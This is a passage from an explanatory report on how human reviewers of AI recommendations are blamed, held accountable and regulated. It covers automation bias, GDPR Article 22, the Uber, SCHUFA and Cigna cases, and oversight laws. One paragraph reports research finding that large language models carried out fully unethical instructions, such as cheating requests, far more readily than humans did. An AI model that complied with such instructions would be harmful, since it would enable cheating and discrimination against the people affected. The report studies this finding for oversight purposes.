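A physician who rejects standard advice loses the benefits of both following the AI and providing conventional treatment, which lowered the physician's rating by 1.90 points in 2020. Rejecting nonstandard advice loses only the first benefit and gains the second, so the net drop was only 0.54 points. According to these ratings, rejecting nonstandard advice would not have protected physicians, although lawyers had worried that they would reject it for that reason.

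The American pattern was the same in 2023, but following the AI was worth only 0.42 points, about a third as much as before. Rejecting standard advice cost 0.71 points, and rejecting nonstandard advice made no significant difference. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to follow AI would strengthen as its use spread, because people's ideas of what is reasonable depend partly on what seems common. It had instead weakened by 2023. The two studies worded the question differently, however, and the 2020 results exclude about a third of participants, who had failed comprehension checks. (The 2020 findings also held with everyone included.)

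Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. The physicians were more lenient overall than the lay participants, but they also rated accepting standard advice as more reasonable (6.03) than rejecting it (5.31). A panel of experienced managers might similarly judge a colleague's promotion decision less harshly than employees would, but might still judge the colleague more harshly for overriding the AI's advice than for following it.

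An AI's correct finding can count against a radiologist who missed it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues ran with more than 1,300 participants. Participants considered radiologists more culpable for missing an abnormality if an AI had detected it. Bernstein said that missing an abnormality the AI had found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI involved. Without the AI's finding, a jury would lack evidence that someone looking at the same scan could have found the problem.

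The order of work also affects blame. In a follow-up study, researchers gave mock jurors a hypothetical malpractice case and varied how the radiologist used the AI (Penn State, 2026). Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in his duty of care if he read the scan once, compared with 53% if he read it twice. He reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions, so the jurors apparently gave him credit for visible diligence. It is unknown whether a second reading would also reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

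Together these results give a cautious reviewer a reason to follow the AI even when she doubts it. Let *p* be her estimate of the probability that a recommendation is wrong, *F* the blame she would get for following a wrong one, and *R* the blame for rejecting a right one. If she follows it, her expected blame is *pF*. If she overrides it, her expected blame is (1 − *p*)*R*. Overriding is safer for her only when

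*p* > *R* / (*F* + *R*)

If a decision-maker would be blamed equally for following a wrong recommendation (*F*) and overriding a right one (*R*), she should override whenever she thinks the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. With invented blame values of 3 for *F* and 5 for *R*, she is safer following it unless she is more than 62.5% sure it is wrong. She would then approve a recommendation she thinks has a 60% chance of being a mistake.

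This incentive may sometimes benefit the organisation. Most overrides in the bail study by Angelova and colleagues made decisions worse, so an incentive to override less could have improved them. But it also discourages the manager from overriding a score when she can see from the leave record that it is wrong. She will be less discouraged if she can show the record to anyone who questions her, since that should reduce *R*. People can also override despite the incentive. Tobia and colleagues point out that a physician who is confident that the AI's advice will harm the patient should reject it despite the protection that following it would give.

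### Can managers hide behind the system?

People seem to be less angry about discrimination when an algorithm, rather than a person, is responsible. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman et al., 2023) reports this finding from a series of studies, in which participants were also less likely to hold the company legally liable. Bigman and colleagues suggest this is because people judge discrimination partly by its motive and do not think machines are motivated by prejudice.

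Using an algorithm gives a company only limited protection from blame. Participants were more outraged by a discriminatory hiring algorithm if male programmers at a company known for sexism had created it, presumably because they could then attribute the motive to a human. Companies also received less praise when an algorithm reduced gender inequality than when employees did. A firm that leaves decisions to an algorithm may therefore receive less credit as well as less blame.

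Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, found nearly the opposite. In four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Their report is a conference poster, so it deserves less weight than the journal article, but the two share an author and there is no obvious reason to dismiss either. People may increasingly expect algorithms to be biased, and if so, the protection that Bigman and colleagues found could already be shrinking.

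Both projects compared an algorithm with a human, and neither tested a manager who approves an algorithm's recommendation. The driving experiments suggest that such a manager would be less protected from blame than her employer, because she had a chance to stop the mistake. A human resources director who buys the system but never reviews a case is better protected, because if a promotion goes wrong, she can blame the software and the manager who signed the decision. This is an inference from separate experiments, but if it is right, some people in a firm can avoid blame by using a hybrid system, and the reviewer may be blamed instead.

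Managers may also use a system to avoid blaming themselves. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to instruct machines to do tasks in which cheating paid. People requested more cheating when they could set the machine a general goal or train it with examples than when they had to tell it outright what to do. The result was the same whether they chose to delegate or had to.

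Delegation through vague goals is common in management. A manager who would never write "mark down parents" might ask for a ranking that "minimises the cost of absence", and let the software mark parents down because they take more leave. A plausible explanation is that a vague request lets people benefit from cheating without having to think of themselves as cheats, though the experiments measured what people asked for, not how they felt about it.

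A human assistant might refuse such a request. Köbis and colleagues found that large language models were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions given in ordinary language. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. In a hybrid process, the reviewer may be the only person left who could object. But she sees a list of names and scores, and may not know what the software was told to minimise.

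### Blame without accountability

Finding someone to blame can end an inquiry before anyone has explained what went wrong. Elish describes how newspapers attributed the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to human error. Operators had made the accident much worse by shutting off pumps that were supplying cooling water to the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Replacing the operators would not have fixed that problem. A presidential commission also stressed the operators' failures, but it looked into the reasons for them and recommended more attention to how people interact with such systems.

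Accountability requires someone who can explain the decision as well as someone who takes responsibility for it. A director who accepts responsibility in advance gives employees someone to blame and perhaps someone to pay compensation, but she may still be unable to explain to them why the employee ranked fourteenth scored lower than the one ranked ninth.

Suppose an employee is passed over for a post because the ranking software counted her six months of parental leave as absence. The firm reprimands the manager who approved the ranking, and most employees think that is fair. Unless someone also finds and corrects the error and reconsiders her case, she still won't get the post, and next year's ranking will penalise the next person who takes leave.

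## Does having to answer for a decision make reviewers more careful?

Having to justify a decision can make people think harder, but mainly if they know beforehand that they will have to justify it and can't guess what their audience wants to hear. Those conditions are hard to meet in an organisation that has bought an AI system and expects its staff to use it. If reviewers have to give reasons only when they override the AI, accountability may even make them less careful, because approving the recommendation is the safer choice.

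### What accountability does to thinking

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on how people judge and choose when they expect to have to justify their decisions. They concluded that accountability encourages self-critical thinking mainly when people learn of it before forming an opinion and don't know their audience's views. It also helps if the audience cares about how they decided rather than about a particular result.

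Someone who doesn't know what her audience thinks can't simply agree with it, so she has to prepare for objections of several kinds. If she does know, it is easiest to adopt the audience's view. If she has already decided, she will probably look for arguments for her decision.

Suppose the promotion manager learns, before choosing the ten employees, that a panel from another department will ask how she chose them. She has a reason to read the files and consider whether the employee ranked fourteenth deserves a post. If the director who bought the ranking software chairs the panel, the manager can satisfy him by approving the software's ranking. If she hears about the panel only after signing the list, she may read the same files to find support for the ten names on it.

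The effect also depends on what the reviewer has to answer for. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, distinguish process accountability, which is for how a person decides, from outcome accountability, which is for the result. Most organisations combine the two. In the laboratory research they review, process accountability usually worked better. It made people less likely to let past spending keep them in a failing investment, and it led them to search for information more thoroughly. One proposed reason is that answering for results makes people so anxious that their thinking grows rigid, while people who answer for their method feel safe as long as they can defend it.

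Outcome accountability helped in some tasks. Patil and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which it improved performance on tasks that required judging a case as a whole but worsened it on simple analytical ones. They also cite a 1986 experiment by Arkes and colleagues in which participants had a statistical rule for making their judgements. Those who had to answer for their accuracy were less likely to use the rule and tried to improve on it. Patil and colleagues see this as a sign that outcome accountability can encourage ingenuity. But a reviewer who tries to improve on an accurate AI will usually make its decisions worse, as most of the judges in the bail study did, so pressure to be right could increase overrides without improving them.

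Process accountability doesn't always help either. A 2017 article, *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, reports two experiments in which people had to justify their judgements on randomly selected trials. One task depended on remembering similar past cases and the other on weighing separate pieces of information. Having to justify their judgements didn't change people's accuracy or how they made the judgements, but it did make them less confident.

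### A simulated flight

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied whether accountability reduces automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's 1990s report to NASA, describes in detail the simulated flight their research group used. Students used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. An automated aid announced these events and recommended what to do. The students knew the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and other instruments were always right.

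One experiment in the NASA report did not vary accountability, but it shows how much room there was for improvement. Half of its 80 students had the aid and half did not. In 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (errors of omission), compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (errors of commission), although the correct information was on the same screen. Overall, they responded correctly slightly more often than the students without the aid. They underrated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%.

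*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) found less of this bias among people who felt accountable for their performance or accuracy. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) reported that making students answer for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias. To do well on either measure, students had to read the task's gauges and map correctly, which gave them a reason to check them. A reviewer who answers only for how many files she closes in a day has a reason to skip such checks.

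Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, another study from the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of modern computerised aircraft fly simulated scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots they would have to account for themselves made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors.

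The researchers found that second pattern only by looking through the data afterwards, and it may simply mean that careful pilots also feel accountable. A pilot used to answering for passengers' lives may not be much affected by having to explain herself to a researcher. Similarly, a new form might not make an experienced manager much more careful if she already takes promotions seriously, and a manager who doesn't may treat it as paperwork.

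### Later experiments

A 2017 experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who were not accountable for their performance. This suggests that accountability helps most when the advice is poor, though the groups were small.

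*Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) reports a less straightforward benefit from a study in which 40 people worked with an AI as its partner, not its supervisor. Those who expected to justify their strategy took longer and did worse at their own part of the work, while the AI did better at its part. A firm that assesses each manager on her own results might therefore see only the drawbacks of accountability.

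*Check the box!*, a 2023 experiment on choosing job applicants with an AI's help, is closer to the promotion example. Participants who learned about the system's errors checked its output more thoroughly, but those who were told about their own responsibility did not. Participants who checked more thoroughly also chose more suitable applicants.

Telling people they are responsible is a weak form of accountability, or perhaps not accountability at all. *Check the box!* treats responsibility as a duty to complete a task, which need not involve explaining the decision to anyone. A policy that makes the manager "responsible for the final decision" may therefore change little if nobody ever asks her about her decisions.

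Paying people for accuracy is another way to make them answer for results. All the recruiters and bankers in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment had this incentive, so the experiment can't show whether they would have chosen worse without it.

### When only overrides need a reason

A reviewer who has to explain her overrides but not her approvals has to do extra work whenever she disagrees with the AI. Let *k* be the cost of writing a reason and defending it. With *p*, *F* and *R* as before (the probability that the AI is wrong, and the costs to her of following a wrong recommendation and overriding a right one), overriding is cheaper for her only when

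*p* > (*R* + *k*) / (*F* + *R*)

Suppose, with invented figures, that wrongly following the AI or wrongly overriding it would cause a reviewer as much trouble as 100 minutes of extra work. If overriding took no extra time, she would be better off doing it whenever she was more than 50% sure the AI was wrong. If every override took an hour of writing and meetings, she would need to be more than 80% sure.

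The rule can also discourage her from opening the file at all. Suppose one recommendation in ten is wrong, five minutes of reading always shows whether it is, and nobody blames her for a correct override. If she approves without reading, she has a one-in-ten chance of 100 minutes' trouble, so she loses an average of 10 minutes per case. The table compares this with reading every file and overriding the AI when it is wrong, again with invented figures.

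| What the firm requires | Approve without reading | Read, and override if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| A reason for each override, taking 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 8 minutes |
| A reason for each override, taking 60 minutes | 10 minutes | 11 minutes |
| A reason for every decision, taking 60 minutes | 70 minutes | 65 minutes |

In the third row, the reviewer saves time by not reading, although reading would catch every mistake. Requiring a reason for every decision solves this only if approvals take as long to justify as overrides. If she can justify an approval in one minute with a stock sentence, approving unread comes to 11 minutes and reading to 11.9, so she again has a reason not to read.

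*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) analyses a similar problem with a formal model in which a person with some private information receives a recommendation, then chooses between a safe option and a risky one. If an algorithm advises a test, for example, a doctor may order it because she fears skipping it and missing a diagnosis. If people stand to lose by departing from recommendations, they follow them more often and make less use of what they know themselves. Under certain assumptions, the algorithm's designer should give recommendations less often as people stand to lose more by departing from them. A firm whose managers hesitate to override the AI might therefore have it make recommendations only in clear cases.

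The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) to recommend action in immigration cases, including deportations. Officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, according to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*. *Home Office AI tool may influence immigration decisions, critics say* (Booth, 2024) reports that campaigners told the *Guardian* the tool could make it too easy to rubber-stamp its proposals, and that the government replied that a human remains responsible for each decision. The Home Office also said, in an account quoted by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, that it sets no targets for how many recommendations staff accept or reject. Privacy International complained to the ICO about the tool in August 2025.

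Although officials have no targets to meet, which removes one kind of pressure, they still have to do extra work to explain a rejection. But the rule alone doesn't show that they accept recommendations they doubt. To test whether they do, the Home Office could require officials in some randomly chosen offices to give reasons for accepting recommendations as well as rejecting them, and see whether they reject more than officials elsewhere.

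### Judges who need cover

American courts provide better evidence that a recommendation can protect the person who follows it. Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023) summarises a change in Kentucky, where judges setting bail could already see an algorithm's risk score for each defendant. In June 2011, they also began to receive recommendations, but only for defendants with scores below a cut-off. This let researchers separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the score.

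*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. If judges would otherwise have been lenient with 50 of every 100 such defendants (an invented figure), the recommendation would have raised that to 65 to 70. Albright suggests that the recommendations made mistakes less damaging to judges. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point out that she followed the algorithm's recommendation.

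The results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because judges may also have read the recommendation as official guidance on what a given score meant. Either way, the risk scores had not changed. A firm that adds the word "promote" to a list of scores could therefore change what its managers do without telling them anything new about the employees.

Public pressure seems to have a similar effect when judges know what the public wants. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, the judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but they returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct changed little, so the extra scrutiny did not clearly improve their decisions. A judge who fears headlines about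 a released defendant might also detain more people without an algorithm, so the judges may have been responding to voters rather than to the recommendation. Still, we would expect this behaviour from Lerner and Tetlock's conclusions about people who answer to an audience with known views.

### Staff with real caseloads

Patil and colleagues give two reasons why laboratory results may not carry over to organisations. The first is that in most experiments on process accountability, participants did not know what method their evaluators considered good, which encouraged them to think broadly. Employees usually do know, from manuals, training and watching colleagues, so they may follow the accepted method even when it is a bad one. If a firm's accepted method is to start from the AI's ranking, a manager can defend her process without having examined anyone's file.

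The second reason is that people infer how others see them from being held accountable. In many experiments, a researcher interviewed participants about their reasoning, which may have made them feel that their views mattered. At work, people can take the same demand as a sign that their employer thinks they are incompetent. Patil and colleagues point out that small changes in wording can matter, such as asking people to help others understand their view instead of telling them to justify it. If override forms seem like accusations, managers may avoid overrides so they don't have to fill in the forms.

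An experiment with working professionals supports the first concern. In *Do the Right Thing* (1999), staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes encouraged them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to, and did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information. The effects differed considerably from those in laboratory studies.

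Reviewers may also have too many cases to check carefully. The students in Skitka's simulation were busy, but they could check the aid by glancing at another part of the screen. A manager who needs five minutes to check each of 200 files would need almost 17 hours. Accountability may make her more willing to spend that time, but if she has only one afternoon, she can't check every file. She may also spend part of the afternoon preparing a defence of the list, which leaves even less time to read the files.

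## When does the law count human involvement as real?

European data protection law counts human involvement as real only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and actually considers the case. In 2023 Uber lost a case in Amsterdam because it could not show that its reviewers had considered the cases before them. The United States has no such general rule, although California has adopted a similar test.

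### What "solely automated" means

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Losing a job clearly qualifies as such an effect, and missing a promotion may well qualify too. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the EU's highest court treats the article as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

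According to the legal site Mondaq, the prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

A firm that automatically promoted its ten highest scorers would therefore probably need one of these exceptions. It would not need one if a manager really judged the cases, which gives firms a reason to add a reviewer who does as little as possible. European regulators anticipated this. In guidelines quoted in the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), they wrote that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement" and that any oversight must be more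 than a "token gesture".

### Uber's risk team

Four drivers went to court in Amsterdam after Uber closed their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber replied that software had only raised the suspicion. It said a specialised team then investigated, and two of its members had to agree before Uber closed an account. According to the law firm De Clercq, the district court accepted this explanation in 2021 and found that people had been meaningfully involved.

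The appeal court disagreed in April 2023 about three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber did not explain how its staff had influenced those decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary adds that Uber had not shown that its Kraków team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account.

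Uber's written procedure was stricter than the one most firms use for promotions, since it required two people to agree. But the appeal court wanted evidence of what those two people had done in each driver's case. A firm in the same position would need to record which files its manager opened and what she considered, because a policy document describes only what she was supposed to do. The interview was useful evidence for Uber, although it didn't prove that the interviewer was willing to change her mind.

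In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply with the ruling, and the company faced a penalty of €584,000, according to Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 in a separate case that began with French drivers' complaints. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by the French regulator CNIL, reports that no human intervened when Uber suspended drivers suspected of fraud, or when it suspended or removed drivers with low ratings.

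Uber plans to appeal. In Reuters' *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it had never automated permanent removals, and that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (Nairametrics, 2026) also quotes the company as saying that it ended the practices in 2021 and 2022.

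The brief suspensions matter because Uber does not deny automating them. The regulator treated them as decisions in their own right, since a suspended driver can't earn anything. On that view, a person who reviews the case a few days later may correct the decision but was not involved in making it. The same reasoning would apply to an employer that uses software to suspend staff immediately and has a manager hear appeals afterwards.

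### When the score is already the decision

Uber's staff were supposed to check Uber's own software, but often one company produces a score and another company's employee decides what to do with it. The EU Court of Justice considered this arrangement in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved.

SCHUFA calculates how likely a person is to repay a debt, and banks use this score when deciding on loans. SCHUFA could say that it did not refuse anyone a loan, while a bank could say that its own staff had decided. The court held that the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* stresses the court's observation that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", even when people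 took part in the process.

The ruling also closed a gap in accountability. The law firm Matheson explains that if only the bank's refusal had counted as an automated decision, the applicant could not have demanded an explanation of the score from SCHUFA. The bank might have owed her an explanation, but it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

If the promotion firm bought its ranking from an outside vendor, and its managers promoted nine or ten of the vendor's top ten every year, its employees could argue that the vendor's ranking was the real decision. It is unclear whether that argument would succeed, because SCHUFA concerned loans and the court set no percentage at which reliance becomes "strong".

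A high approval rate also would not show whether the managers' involvement was real, since they may simply agree with the ranking. The firm could defend itself better if they had sometimes recorded their own choices before seeing the ranking.

### Losing an explanation because a human was involved

Adding a human reviewer can leave the person affected with fewer rights. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. In the Uber and Ola cases, the Amsterdam appeal court limited this right to decisions that are solely automated and have significant effects. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) argued that the wording allows a broader reading and noted that the Austrian regulator had adopted one in 2020.

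His objection is practical as well as linguistic. When an algorithm plays a crucial part in a decision, the person affected has just as much reason to want to know how it works, even if a human makes the final decision. On the Amsterdam court's reading, an employee could demand the logic of a ranking that promoted people automatically, but would lose that right if a manager had genuinely reviewed the ranking. Human review would give her someone to complain to, but less information to support her complaint than she would have under full automation.

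Where the right applies, it is fairly demanding. Biber (2024) reports in *Between Humans and Machines* that the Amsterdam court counted several of Uber's and Ola's processes as automated decisions, including assigning rides, setting prices and calculating fraud scores. Metikoš reports that the companies had to disclose the factors they used and, at an aggregate level, how much weight each had. The companies objected that this would reveal trade secrets. The court replied that they could provide partial information, and that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate.

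The EU Court of Justice went further in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. Telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might be suitable. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

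An employee with the fourteenth-highest score might learn from such an explanation that she would have ranked eighth if the software had not counted six months of parental leave as absence. She could use that in an appeal, whereas she might learn nothing about her own case from a list of weights.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act addresses the gap that Metikoš identified. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output, so it can apply even when a manager has the final say. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

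### Four things to check

Courts decide individual cases and rarely provide a list of conditions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, and the Dutch regulator have both tried to describe what a real review involves. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) expressly offers no legal interpretation, and the Dutch document is a consultation draft that warns against using it as a checklist. Someone judging whether a review is real can still use them to ask about the reviewer's authority, information, competence and time.

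**Authority.** The reviewer must be able to change the outcome in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers were officially allowed to change the classification, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. It therefore makes sense to check whether a promotion manager's job description allows her to depart from the ranking, how often she has done so, and what happened to her afterwards.

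According to the Dutch Data Protection Authority, reviewers must consider all the data relevant to the decision, which may include data the algorithm didn't use. If they can't, the decision may still count as solely automated. In one of the authority's examples, software flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer because he clocked in late, but a reviewer sees that he had a dentist's appointment. A reviewer who saw only the low score would miss this. Reviewers may sometimes have to contact the worker, although the authority warns that people can find such questions intrusive.

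**Competence.** The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) says reviewers should understand what the system can and can't do, be shown examples of its failures during their own training, and have expertise in the field when the decision requires it. Judges and police officers in the Basque Country use a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. They reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its results and sometimes followed its recommendations uncritically.

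Competence can also include the confidence to rely on a judgement that is hard to put into words. The Dutch authority imagines an interviewer who thinks a candidate lacks leadership, but sees that an algorithm has given him a 9 based on his cover letter. She may doubt her own view simply because the score looks more precise.

**Time.** The reviewer needs enough time to use her authority, information and competence. How much she needs depends on the task. The EDPS points out that confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence.

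Even a reviewer with the necessary power and understanding can be under instructions that defeat the purpose of the review. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme compared tax records with welfare recipients' reported income and sent out debt notices when the two did not match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, internal targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many employees processed notices without a proper review. The EDPS therefore adds the condition that reviewers have "fitting intentions", which it says depend on the organisation as well as the individual.

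### 1.2 seconds per claim

The American health insurer Cigna became the best-known example of human reviewers spending almost no time on each case. In March 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of the previous year, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work, whereas even five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours.

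Cigna's software, PXDX, compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and treatments the company accepted for it. When they did not match, a doctor could reject claims in batches without opening the patients' files. The doctors had medical qualifications and the authority to approve a claim, but not the time or information to use them. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the doctor's signature had a legal purpose even if it added nothing to the decision.

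Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PXDX was a simple tool for matching codes, not AI, and that it helped the company pay doctors faster for routine, inexpensive procedures. It also said that the reviews happened after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. These points about the software are reasonable, but a patient whose claim is rejected may still have to pay the bill. And if matching codes was enough to settle a claim, it is hard to see what medical judgement the doctor contributed.

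Patients sued Cigna in California, and in March 2025 a federal court allowed part of their case to continue. Their insurance plans said that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary, and the court considered that Cigna could not reasonably interpret this as allowing an algorithm to decide. The ruling was preliminary and did not find that Cigna had wrongly denied particular claims. But it suggests that a contractual promise of human judgement can be enforceable where no equivalent of Article 22 exists. This could matter to an employer whose staff handbook says that managers make all promotion decisions.

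### Current and coming duties

Article 22 mainly restricts what organisations may do without a person. Newer laws also specify what the person must be able to do, or require organisations to test the software.

| Law | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them | 2 December 2027 for employment systems |
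| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations must assign oversight to people with competence, training, authority and support, and employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 for employment systems |
| EU Platform Work Directive | A human must decide to suspend or remove a platform worker | Member states must adopt it by 2 December 2026 |
| California privacy regulations | Businesses must give notice, access and, with exceptions, an opt-out when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | 1 January 2027 for existing uses |
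| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers must have hiring and promotion tools audited for bias each year and notify candidates | Enforced since July 2023 |

The AI Act classifies systems used for hiring, promotion and dismissal as high-risk. Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to them in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed this to December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, such as machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028. Article 26 explicitly covers two of the four conditions, competence and authority. It doesn't mention time, although one could argue that a reviewer who has one afternoon to check 200 files lacks the necessary "support".

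The Platform Work Directive is stricter but applies only to people who work through digital platforms, such as Uber drivers. It requires a human decision and protects the people who oversee the algorithms from dismissal or discipline for overriding them, which would have helped the Polish advisers. Workers can also request a written explanation and a review of important decisions. The directive's effect will depend on how each country writes it into national law and enforces it.

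California's privacy regulations contain the clearest American definition of human involvement. The person must know how to interpret the technology's output, review and analyse that output and any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If the person meets all three conditions, the technology has not replaced human decision-making and the rules do not apply. In some cases, a business does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision. Job seekers value this kind of appeal even when a system makes few mistakes.

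In September 2026 California also banned firing decisions made by AI alone. An employer accused of breaking such a ban will probably argue, as Uber did, that a person was involved. Its records of what that person did will again be important.

New York City's law is easier to avoid. Its rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. A firm could say that its managers consider the score alongside several equally important factors, and that it therefore needs no audit. The law doesn't require anyone to check whether the managers do this.

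American discrimination law offers another route, which doesn't depend on whether a human was meaningfully involved. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software, after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that he says used it. He alleges that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed him to argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 it allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

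If Mobley's argument succeeds, a vendor could be liable for screening out applicants even if the employer's staff made the final decision. As in SCHUFA, the company that produced the score could not avoid responsibility just because someone else acted on it.

### Could these rules make matters worse?

Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and public policy, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and identified two problems. The first is that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them, which fits the evidence that most reviewers' overrides make decisions less accurate.

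The second problem follows from the first. A government agency can answer concerns about a flawed algorithm by pointing out that a person checks every case, which makes it easier to adopt an algorithm the agency should have rejected. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer, much as pilots and drivers have taken the blame for systems they only partly controlled. Green would instead require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan.

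The EDPS shares much of this concern. It warns against treating oversight as a safety net that excuses defective systems, and against using reviewers as scapegoats. But it does not conclude that the law should abandon human oversight. One of its proposals, which draws on work by Laux, is that people should be able to challenge oversight arrangements in court.

The Uber case supports that reply. Without a legal standard for human involvement, the drivers could not have asked a court to decide whether the Kraków team's work was more than symbolic. The court also held Uber responsible, not individual team members, and the regulator later fined the company. A rule addressed to the organisation therefore does not have to shift legal responsibility to the reviewer, although her employer could still reprimand her.

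The reply is weaker against Green's first point. These cases penalised companies for having no real review or failing to prove that they had one. A manager who reads every file carefully and has full authority would probably satisfy Article 22 even if she made the decisions worse. So would one who conscientiously reviews the results of a system the organisation should not have bought. Courts can enforce a duty to have someone consider each case more easily than they can judge whether that person improves the decisions. To show an improvement, an organisation would have to test for it.

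## Which working arrangements make a human check effective?

Reviewers often miss most of an AI's mistakes, and asking them to form their own view first doesn't reliably help. Bringing in a second reviewer when the first disagrees with the AI looks more promising, as does giving reviewers fewer cases to check. But a second reviewer takes more staff time, and checking fewer cases means fewer people get a human review of their case.

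### Sensitivity and threshold

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) describes the reviewer's job as detecting errors and applies signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from background noise. A reviewer's sensitivity is how well she tells wrong outputs from right ones. Her threshold, which the paper calls response bias, is how much evidence of a mistake she needs before she intervenes.

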